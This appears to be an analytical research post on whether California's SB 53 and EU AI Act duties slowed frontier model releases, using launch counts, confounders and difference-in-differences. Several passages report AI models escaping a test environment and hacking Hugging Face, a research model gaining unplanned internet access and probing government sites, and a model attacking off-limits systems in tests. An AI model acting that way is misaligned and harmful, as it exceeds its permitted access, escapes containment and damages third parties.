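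Another possible cause of Anthropic's acceleration is large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, before coding agents were good enough to explain it. Reinforcement learning was the likely cause then, and Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives AI assistance a larger role but agrees that some of the speed-up came because progress had become easier, as with reinforcement learning.

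This dispute matters less for a comparison covering 2026 than for later years, because neither explanation involves the laws and either could hide a slowdown caused by them. In later years, a one-time gain would not raise the pace further, but AI assistance that keeps improving would keep raising the number of launches expected without the laws.

### The break in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how poorly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's internal record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure as a shared basis for safety standards, even though publishing the record showed competitors where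 OpenAI stood.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 40% at a loss of 0.91 to 47% at 0.76.

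Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The change came a month after SB 53 took effect and six months after the EU duties began to apply. A simple before-and-after test would suggest that SB 53 caused this acceleration, which is not a plausible effect of a disclosure law.

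The chart also dates each model by its release. A large training run and the work that follows it take time, so OpenAI probably made the change behind a February 2026 release some months earlier, before SB 53 took effect.

The sevenfold figure is large partly because the earlier rate was low. A rate of 0.022 a year implies that loss fell by less than 0.09 between GPT-3.5's release in March 2022 and February 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. From GPT-4 to November 2026, loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of about 0.04 a year.

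This supports gw's simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the research accumulated in that time all at once and used computing power that was already available. If so, the break was mostly OpenAI catching up, and AI-assisted research need not have caused it. The break could also be a measurement problem, since OpenAI says its set of test text is small, but Mowshowitz doubts this explanation.

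Even a real break in loss may not lead to more releases. METR noted in December that capability indexes, including the ECI, show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One hypothesis for the mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. OpenAI's launch count fell by one between the same months of 2025 and 2026. Either better pretraining did little to speed up OpenAI's releases, or something else, possibly including SB 53, offset its effect.

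Anthropic has since published a loss curve, which also falls over time. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out much of what labs do before a launch. OpenAI has also suggested that pretraining could advance rapidly as soon as 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so these advances could also confound a comparison around that date.

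### Smaller steps between releases

Labs can train an existing base model further and release the result without repeating the pretraining run. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI had 14 launch days between August 2024 and December 2025, although its pretraining hardly improved over most of that time.

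Many of these steps are small. In an older table from Epoch AI, GPT-5.1 scores 150.25 on the ECI and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic's steps also shrank. The three launches that raised its best score between October 2024 and May 2025 added an average of 4.4 points each, and the next three, through November 2025, added an average of 2.3.

METR's estimate can be used to check roughly how much smaller steps between models contributed. Anthropic's launch days rose by a factor of 3.67 after the EU date. If its capabilities advanced 1.9 times as fast, the steps must have shrunk by a factor of about 1.9 to account for the rest. With METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the steps would have shrunk by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. The two measures cover slightly different periods, and a small model can add a launch without raising the lab's best score. Still, the calculation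 suggests that smaller steps contributed about as much to Anthropic's increase as faster progress did.

Labs began moving from rare flagships to frequent updates before either law applied, as the repeated updates to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 show. Segreto describes this move as a one-time gain, because a lab can only discover once that it can ship smaller increments more often. If so, projecting the earlier growth forward would overstate both the number of launches to expect without the laws and any slowdown attributed to them.

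The laws might also affect how much models change from one release to the next. The reporting duties give labs a reason to combine updates, but the leeway that both laws allow for modified models can make a small update easier to release than a new model. An analyst who assumes the laws have no influence on the size of these changes could miss an effect in either direction.

### Competition and revenue

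A lab that launches late can lose customers to its rivals. Segreto argues that any lab that starts releasing models less often loses revenue from developers within a quarter, though he gives no data on how many customers switch.

The pressure probably increased as coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became more useful. Willison dates a noticeable improvement in these agents to November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 launched. In 2026 he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had found products that customers would pay heavily for, citing stories of companies surprised by their AI bills. The improvement came after the EU duties applied and about six weeks before SB 53 did. It would therefore raise the release rate in the later period of both comparisons, though part of the effect would fall just before SB 53 applied.

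Revenue also pays for chips and staff, so it can affect releases long after the sales are made. Competition may reduce the delays the laws cause as well as hide them. A lab that would lose many customers if it released a model a week late has good reason to hire a separate team to write transparency reports while its developers finish the model.

### Mollick's conjecture

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, proposed that even very limited AI self-improvement should make labs ship models and products more often. He thought this appeared to be happening at Anthropic and OpenAI, but at no other lab. If he is right, more frequent releases are evidence of AI-assisted research, and that research confounds the before-and-after comparison much more for some labs than for others.

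SwiftAlerts tested this the next day by plotting flagship releases since early 2023. Anthropic's annual rate roughly tripled over that period, and OpenAI's more than doubled. DeepSeek kept a steady pace, Meta declined, and Google was nearly flat through 2025 before a burst of releases in spring 2026. These results match Mollick's pattern. SwiftAlerts proposes that each model helps engineers build the tools for its successor, although the model doesn't learn between versions.

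The article acknowledges that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often could produce the same curves. It also cites more efficient chip software and the arrival of prominent researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as developments that fit the theory. But both could speed up a lab without any self-improvement, and the researchers had moved only that week, too late to affect the releases on the chart.

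The pattern also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's rate of launch days rose by only 22% after the EU date, much less than its rate of flagship releases. Anthropic and OpenAI are also the two labs that Willison credits with finding products customers will pay for, so a difference in release rates between labs may simply reflect commercial success. Mollick's conjecture is plausible, but the chart would look much the same if it were wrong.

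### Can the causes be separated?

Analysts often use regression to estimate the law's effect on releases while holding compute, staff and AI assistance constant. This works only if the causes vary separately, and at frontier labs they mostly rise together.

Even one steady trend makes the law's effect harder to estimate. Suppose the data cover equal periods before and after a law, and compute grows steadily throughout. Time then explains 75% of the variation in the variable marking whether the law applied, because that variable also rises over time, from 0 before the law to 1 after it. Adjusting for the trend multiplies the standard error of the law's effect by 1/√(1 − 0.75) = 2, so an analyst would need about four times as many launches to detect the same delay. Even without this adjustment, detecting a delay of one week per launch took 33 years of data on each side of the law.

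Separating the other causes from one another is harder still. In Kwa's formula, research becomes twice as fast if labour becomes 3.5 times as productive with no extra compute, if compute grows 4.7-fold with no gain in labour productivity, or if compute triples and labour productivity rises by 44%, so the doubling alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred. The weights given to labour and compute are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, weights them equally and allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. She estimates that sustaining a doubled pace at Anthropic may now need about ten times the labour, nearly three times Kwa's figure.

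Anthropic has the same difficulty separating the causes of faster progress when it applies its own safety policy. As Cotra describes it, one threshold in that policy requires both a doubling of progress and a plausible case that AI caused it, rather than growth in compute or other inputs. METR had internal data and staff interviews and still called its 80% figure substantially uncertain. An outsider with only release dates has far less evidence. Epoch AI found a similar problem with the acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of compute to produce answers all arrived within a few months.

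Better data on compute would help, but adjusting for compute can remove part of a law's effect on releases. Suppose a law makes investors more cautious, so a lab buys fewer chips and releases 10% fewer models. The law's paperwork then prevents 5% of the remaining releases. The full effect is a fall of 14.5%, because 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A regression that holds compute constant compares this lab with one that has the same reduced number of chips, so it finds only the 5%. If a law instead reassured investors and led to more spending, the same adjustment would hide the resulting increase in releases.

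This problem is probably small for releases in 2026, because labs had committed to most of the chips before SB 53 existed. It will grow as data centres from later investment decisions start operating. Adjusting for the compute used for a particular model is already riskier, since a lab can move chips from training to safety testing within days of a rule taking effect. It is safer to adjust for capacity that a lab ordered before lawmakers proposed the rule, but an analyst would need order dates, which labs rarely publish.

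## Delays in 2026 that had other causes

Causes other than a transparency law can slow releases as well as speed them up, so g in the formula r = g(1 − d) can fall below 1. If security incidents and federal orders cut launches by 10% and the law has no effect, g and r are both 0.9. An analyst who assumes that g is 1 will then wrongly attribute the 10% drop to the law.

Claude Fable 5 set a capability record on 9 June 2026, and the next record came 84 days later, on 1 September. That was the longest gap between records since the EU duties began, and it includes 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers started. The labs and the US government gave reasons other than European fines for the delays, though the dates alone might suggest that labs held back their best models to avoid such fines.

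| Date in 2026 | Model | Effect | Length | Who decided | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Access for selected organisations only | About two months, until a public model of the same class | Anthropic | The model's hacking ability |
| 12 June | Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawal from all customers | 19 days | Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | National security |
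| 12 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Withdrawal from all customers | 14 days for some US organisations | As for Fable 5 | National security |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | Preview for a small group of partners | 13 days | OpenAI, at the government's request | The government's request |
| After a July incident | OpenAI's newest models | Pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI | Stronger containment and monitoring |
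| August | Future versions of GPT-6 Astra | Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | OpenAI | Stricter safety and security requirements |
| 7 August | GPT-6 Astra | Slower development and a later launch | "Several weeks"; launch on 3 September | OpenAI | Possibly critical hacking ability |
| 20 September | OpenAI's newest models | Pause in training | 11 days | OpenAI | A research model's unplanned internet access |
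| November | Anthropic's next frontier model | Later start to pretraining | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Anthropic | Time to improve security and alignment |

### Restricted releases and federal orders

Anthropic chose the first of these delays. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had a model so good at hacking. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, which makes the stated reason credible. Other customers waited until June for Claude Fable 5, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes as a Mythos-class model with safeguards for broader use. SB 53 did not require this wait, because Anthropic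 could have sold Mythos Preview to anyone if it had published a transparency report and followed its own framework.

In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that the government's actions that summer amounted to one in practice. Early access need not delay a launch if the government tests a model while the lab is still testing it. If the government starts only after the lab has finished, its testing could add a month, probably far more than a transparency report would.

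On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards that the company considered minor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

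The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and access began returning the next day. News reports put the length of the suspension at anywhere from two to three weeks, and based on the dates it was 19 days for Fable 5. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 sooner because the government approved it on 26 June, The Free Press Journal reported.

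This was probably the most drastic government action against a frontier model in 2026, but it does not affect the launch-day count because Fable 5 had already launched. Anthropic even launched Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, while customers still could not use Fable 5. To capture events like this, an analyst needs a second measure, such as the number of days customers could use a lab's best model.

The delay to GPT-5.6 does appear in the release dates. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. The general launch came 13 days after this restricted preview. OpenAI's launches that year were 33 days apart on average, so the request reduced the launch count by at most about 0.4.

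In both cases the government acted on national security grounds and was not enforcing a duty to publish anything, so neither is evidence that SB 53 or the AI Act delays releases. Opponents of AI regulation can still reasonably cite both as examples of government slowing access to new models.

### Late training and late launches

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some research while it improved its containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and says the largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August and was for future versions of Astra.

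Astra itself was late for a partly separate reason. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing and limiting dangerous capabilities. OpenAI later confirmed that level and said it had delayed parts of development and release for several weeks. It did not say when it would otherwise have launched Astra, so outsiders cannot tell how many days the release was delayed.

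OpenAI paused training again in September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* called it the second pause in three months, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and training resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Dating the pause by news coverage would make it seem much longer, because The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) appeared on 27 September and the reports of the restart appeared 27 days later, on 24 October.

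OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, both during that pause. It had presumably finished most of their training beforehand. A count of September launches would therefore show OpenAI moving unusually fast while its training was paused. Any effect on launches would come later, when the models whose training was paused were due.

The lag is even longer for Anthropic's delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic's current models remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude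 model pretraining to January*).

If the run starts in January and takes three to four months, as the largest runs do by outside estimates, pretraining will end in April or May 2027. The launch will come later, after further training and testing. A comparison of launches before and after New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 would therefore count the delayed model among those launched under the law, although Anthropic decided on the delay in 2026 and gave a reason other than the law.

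The postponement may not slow Anthropic at all. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have finished pretraining other models and be moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. The announcement alone isn't enough to tell whether this is right, but if it is, Anthropic could launch more models than usual in early 2027. However, Amodei also said the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from its frontier teams to projects that include alignment, which is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

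Some of the new safeguards will outlast the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run a trained model. With a fixed supply of chips, monitoring an entire workload would therefore reduce the work completed to about 83% (1/1.2) of its previous level. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve later models. Unlike a single pause, these measures apply to each run or model, so they could slow releases for as long as the policies last.

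### Long gaps at Google, Meta and xAI

Google launched no top-end model in the 236 days between Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February and Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google had fallen behind again, and suggested internal politics, a lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI as likely causes. This is a columnist's guess, but it fits the pattern of releases. Google released six models during the gap, all of them smaller. Some came out while the same reporting duties applied, so those duties alone don't explain why only the largest model was missing.

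Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and Muse Spark 368 days later, on 8 April 2026. Both laws began to apply during this gap, and Meta had publicly warned that European rules would slow developers. But the EU duties began four months into the gap, so the laws might have lengthened it but cannot have started it.

xAI's longest gap around SB 53 ran for 151 days, from 19 September 2025 to 17 February 2026. It contains both the day Newsom signed the law and the day the law took effect. A gap becomes a delay only if the lab had meant to launch sooner, so an analyst needs evidence of a missed target before looking for its cause. Even then, a model that scores poorly and a data centre that opens late can each produce the same gap as a slow legal review.

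### Had the frontier paused in August?

By mid-August several commentators thought the race had halted. Siegler wrote on 19 August that labs seemed to have paused "at the all-important frontier", though without any formal agreement. He listed possible reasons besides caution: labs might want to shut out competitors, they might want to cut spending before selling shares to the public, or they might have run out of computing power. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but that neither was stopping.

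Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that frontier releases were clearly slowing and blamed politics, according to *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. OpenAI had not released its next generation, and Anthropic had not formally launched a model that had finished training in February. Patel also argued that both companies had added overly aggressive filters to reassure regulators, and that their internal models were pulling further ahead of their public ones.

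The releases resumed two weeks later with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and OpenAI had three launch days each in the six weeks after 19 August, so the idea of a paused frontier was quickly proved wrong as a forecast of a lasting halt.

It was more accurate as a description of that moment. On 19 August the public record on the ECI was still Fable 5's 162.5, while Epoch AI's trend line implied about 164.7. That 2.2-point gap equals roughly eight weeks of progress. Astra's score of 166 then put the frontier slightly above the line. OpenAI's own schedule was less unusual. The company went 56 days without a launch between GPT-5.6 and Astra, the same as its gap the previous winter and slightly shorter than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

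Patel was right that politics had affected releases, since the government's request held back GPT-5.6 and its order took Fable 5 off the market. There is weaker evidence that politics delayed Astra, the most important model missing in August. OpenAI attributed that delay to its own test results and detailed the safeguards it was adding. Political pressure may still have made the company more careful. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted that the administration was still working out rules for reviewing models before release, and a lab had good reason to avoid another incident during that time.

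Patel's complaint about filters also has some support. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and OpenAI expected Astra's to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Both companies said the safeguards were meant to prevent misuse. If he is right about the motive, pressure from regulators can make a model less useful without delaying it, and that effect would not show up in a count of releases.

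Computing power was scarce too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. That shortage followed the launch, so it does not show that a lack of chips had delayed Astra. The same article reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival labs. Such a pause would make the comparison much harder, because a law covering every lab might also slow them all at once.

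### Recounting without the disrupted months

The simplest check is to end the comparison before the disruption began. Ending it on 31 May 2026 excludes the federal orders, the preview of GPT-5.6 and everything that followed. Ending it on 31 March also excludes the restriction on Mythos Preview. The table uses the same five labs and launch days as before, and ends the earlier period on the same calendar date.

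| Comparison | Before | After | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties, full year | 30 | 36 | 1.20 |
| EU duties, both periods ending on 31 May | 25 | 29 | 1.16 |
| EU duties, without Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | 30 | 34 | 1.13 |
| SB 53, 1 January to 13 August | 23 | 26 | 1.13 |
| SB 53, 1 January to 31 May | 15 | 16 | 1.07 |
| SB 53, 1 January to 31 March | 7 | 8 | 1.14 |
| SB 53, 1 January to 13 August, without Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | 23 | 24 | 1.04 |

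Excluding the summer months slightly lowers the ratios for the main comparisons, whereas it would raise them if the summer's events had hidden a speed-up. The disrupted period, 1 June to 13 August, had ten launch days in 2026, compared with eight in the same period of 2025. Using shorter periods also makes the estimates less precise. For the SB 53 comparison ending on 31 May, the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 2.16, which includes both roughly a halving and a doubling.

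Leaving out the affected models is a harsh test because it treats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as if they had never launched, although both did. The comparison is also uneven unless the analyst removes delayed models from the earlier period too, such as OpenAI's o3, which came out 117 days after its announcement, long before either law applied. The two rows without Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are best read as a lower bound.

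A fairer method moves each model to the date it would have launched without the event. GPT-5.6 moves from 9 July to 26 June, and Fable 5 keeps its date. Neither model crosses a dividing date, so the launch-day totals remain 36 for the EU comparison and 26 for SB 53.

Unlike the other delays, Astra's could have moved a release out of a comparison window. Up to 13 August, there were five capability records before SB 53 and four after it, a ratio of 0.80. If OpenAI had launched Astra by that date with the same score, there would have been five on each side and no apparent slowdown. Nobody knows whether Astra would have been ready, but this was the only count that showed fewer records under SB 53, and OpenAI's decision to postpone one launch for security reasons could explain it.

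The same change has the opposite effect on a count that ends on 3 September. In the actual order, Fable 5.1 set a record with 164 and Astra beat it two days later with 166, so the SB 53 period has six records. If Astra had come first, Fable 5.1 would not have set a record and the total would be five, so postponing Astra added a record. For this measure, an analyst who changes a date has to recalculate the whole sequence.

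These corrections apply only to launches. Training delays need a separate list, with the date each run stopped or was due to start, and a later window for measuring their effects. OpenAI's August hold and September pause could affect models released from late 2026 onwards, while Anthropic's postponed run should be considered in a comparison that includes 2027.

### Could the transparency laws have contributed?

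OpenAI did not mention SB 53 or the AI Act in either of its long statements about the summer's delays. Anthropic did not mention them in its statement on the June order, nor did Amodei in his explanation for the late pretraining run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) does link to a site about SB 53, but it does so in a proposal for stronger legislation, as an example of existing rules on risk assessment.

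This silence is moderately good evidence that the law wasn't the cause, because a company that found the reporting duties burdensome had an obvious opportunity to complain. But a lab may prefer to credit its own caution, and Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has little reason to blame it. The law may also have had an indirect effect that nobody at the company attributed to it.

If SB 53 contributed to Astra's delay, it most plausibly did so by requiring a large developer to follow its own published framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. If that policy is part of the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53, ignoring it could have broken state law. But OpenAI had such a policy before SB 53 existed and might have followed it anyway,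 so the law would have caused part of the delay only if OpenAI would otherwise have made an exception.

That influence has limits. A penalty of at most $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of holding back a flagship model. Labs can also rewrite their policies, as long as they publish material changes and their reasons. The Next Web reported that Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, arguing that stopping while rivals continued would make the world less safe. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning went further than its existing policy. The company said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

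The law could also affect training through incident reporting. A lab that must tell California about a critical safety incident within 15 days cannot easily keep the incident quiet, and may stop training sooner so that it has a convincing response to report. This probably mattered little for the July incident. Hugging Face was the victim and published its own timeline of the intrusion, so the public would have learned of it without any law. The reporting duty could matter more for an incident that stays inside a lab, since no outside company would be able to disclose it.

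A lab may also keep working on a model to get better results to publish. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. A result like Sol's would be awkward to publish in the transparency report for a model with critical hacking ability. But OpenAI had a stronger reason to keep working, because its models had just broken into another company's systems.

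## Comparing with developers and markets less exposed to the laws

Analysts can't measure every other cause that changed how often labs released models, but they can use a comparison group to help account for those causes. If other developers experienced the same causes but not the law, the change in their releases shows roughly how the exposed developers' releases would have changed without the law.

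Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In its simplest form, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain it, the estimate is

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

With counts of launches, an analyst can instead compare percentage changes by dividing the exposed group's rate ratio by the comparison group's. A result of 0.8 means that the exposed group's launch rate ended up 20% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as the comparison group's.

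This comparison measures the law's effect only if three assumptions hold. The first is that both groups would have changed alike without the law, which economists call parallel trends. The second is that the exposed group did not change its behaviour before the law applied. The third is that the law did not affect the comparison group, either directly or through the exposed group's response.

### A drug law and a British comparison

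An American law from 1962 shows how much a comparison group can change an estimate. The Kefauver-Harris amendments required drug companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) control over human trials. They also ended automatic approval for drugs the FDA had not acted on within 60 days.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared how many new chemical entities, drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before, were introduced before and after the 1962 US drug amendments. The average fell from 42 a year in 1951 to 1962 to 16 a year in 1963 to 1970, a rate ratio of about 0.39. Peltzman also built a model that predicted new drugs from measures of demand, such as the number of prescriptions, and fitted it to the years before the amendments. He attributed the whole gap between the model's later predictions and the actual counts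 to the amendments.

In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that this gap could have causes other than regulation. Companies might have been running out of easy discoveries. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, had made doctors and companies more cautious. Safety testing had also become more sophisticated and expensive. Martin Baily had earlier tried to separate the shortage of easy discoveries from the effect of regulation with a statistical proxy, but the proxy was no longer significant when Grabowski and his co-authors added five more years of data.

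They used Britain as a comparison group instead. Its drug industry was similar, and the other three causes applied there too, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. They measured the number of new drugs discovered domestically per million dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
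| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

From 1960–61 to 1966–70, American productivity fell about sixfold and British productivity about threefold. Dividing the two ratios gives 0.48, so the American fall was about twice as large as the British one. A before-and-after comparison using only American data would have attributed a sixfold rise in the cost of a new drug to the law. Adding the British comparison reduces the estimate to about a doubling. The study's regressions estimate that the cost rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

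The last row shows that Britain's productivity fell faster than America's after Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, as we would expect if regulation mattered.

Britain was an imperfect comparison. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the American law probably raised their costs too, and Britain had introduced some safety reviews in 1963. Both problems make the British decline larger than it would have been without regulation, which makes the American law look less harmful than it was. Grabowski and colleagues could therefore treat their estimate as cautious.

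The size of this effect is weak evidence about SB 53 or the AI Act, because the amendments required new trials and government approval, while the AI laws mainly require disclosure. The method can be applied to AI only if there is a comparison group less exposed to the laws, as Britain was to the amendments.

### Chinese labs as the comparison group

Chinese labs are the obvious comparison group because they compete in the same field and Epoch AI lists enough of their models to count. The table below shows their models, counted by the same rule as those of the five US labs and over the same two years around 2 August 2025.

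| Lab | 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 5: Qwen2.5-Coder (18 Sep), Qwen2.5 (19 Sep), Qwen2.5-Max (25 Jan), Qwen3 (28 Apr), Qwen3 update (25 Jul) | 9: Qwen3-Max (24 Sep), 3.5 Plus (16 Feb), 3.5 Flash (25 Feb), 3.6 Plus (31 Mar), 3.6 35B (14 Apr), 3.6 Max (20 Apr), 3.6 Flash (27 Apr), 3.7-Max (19 May), 3.7-Plus (2 Jun) |
| DeepSeek | 4: V3 (26 Dec), R1 (20 Jan), V3 update (24 Mar), R1 update (28 May) | 4: V3.2-Exp (29 Sep), V3.2 (1 Dec), V4-Pro (24 Apr), V4 Flash update (31 Jul) |
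| Moonshot | 1: Kimi K2 (12 Jul) | 5: K2 Thinking (6 Nov), K2.5 (27 Jan), K2.6 (20 Apr), K2.7 Code (12 Jun), K3 (16 Jul) |
| Z.ai | 0 | 5: GLM-4.6 (30 Sep), GLM-4.7 (22 Dec), GLM-5 (11 Feb), GLM-5.1 (7 Apr), GLM-5.2 (16 Jun) |
| MiniMax | 0 | 3: M2.5 (12 Feb), M2.7 (18 Mar), M3 (1 Jun) |
| Total | 10 | 26 |

The Chinese total rose by a factor of 2.6, while the US total rose from 30 to 36, a factor of 1.2. The ratio of the US factor to the Chinese one is 0.46, which, taken at face value, means the EU duties cut the US labs' launches by 54%. The interval formula used earlier, extended to all four counts, gives a 95% range of 0.19 to 1.11 for this ratio.

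That is a dramatic result, and it depends heavily on which Chinese labs the analyst includes.

| Comparison group | Before | After | Rate ratio | US ratio divided by it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five labs | 10 | 26 | 2.60 | 0.46 | 0.19 to 1.11 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | 10 | 18 | 1.80 | 0.67 | 0.27 to 1.66 |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | 9 | 13 | 1.44 | 0.83 | 0.31 to 2.21 |
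| DeepSeek only | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.28 to 5.21 |

Leaving out the two labs with no launches in the first year reduces the apparent slowdown from 54% to 33%. When DeepSeek is the only comparison, the US labs seem to have sped up.

The estimate also depends on whether the analyst compares changes in the number of launch days or percentage changes. The Chinese labs went from 10 launch days to 26, and the US labs went from 30 to 36. If the US labs had also gained 16 days, they would have had 46, and their actual total is 22% below that. If they had grown by the same percentage as the Chinese labs, they would have had 78, and their actual total is 54% below that. As *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) discusses, trends can be parallel in logarithms, which correspond to percentage changes, but not in the original units. Because the two groups started from such different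 levels, at most one of these assumptions about US growth can be right, and it is hard to say which.

### A significant result for SB 53 that should not persuade anyone

The Chinese labs look like a better comparison for SB 53, because that law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, GLM-4.7 at 4.4 × 10^24 and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24. The largest of these estimates is about a seventeenth of the threshold.

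From 1 January to 13 August, the Chinese labs had 7 launch days in 2025 and 22 in 2026, while the US labs had 23 and 26. The US ratio of 2026 to 2025 launch days is 0.36 times the Chinese ratio (95% interval 0.13 to 0.996). An analyst could therefore report a statistically significant 64% slowdown under SB 53.

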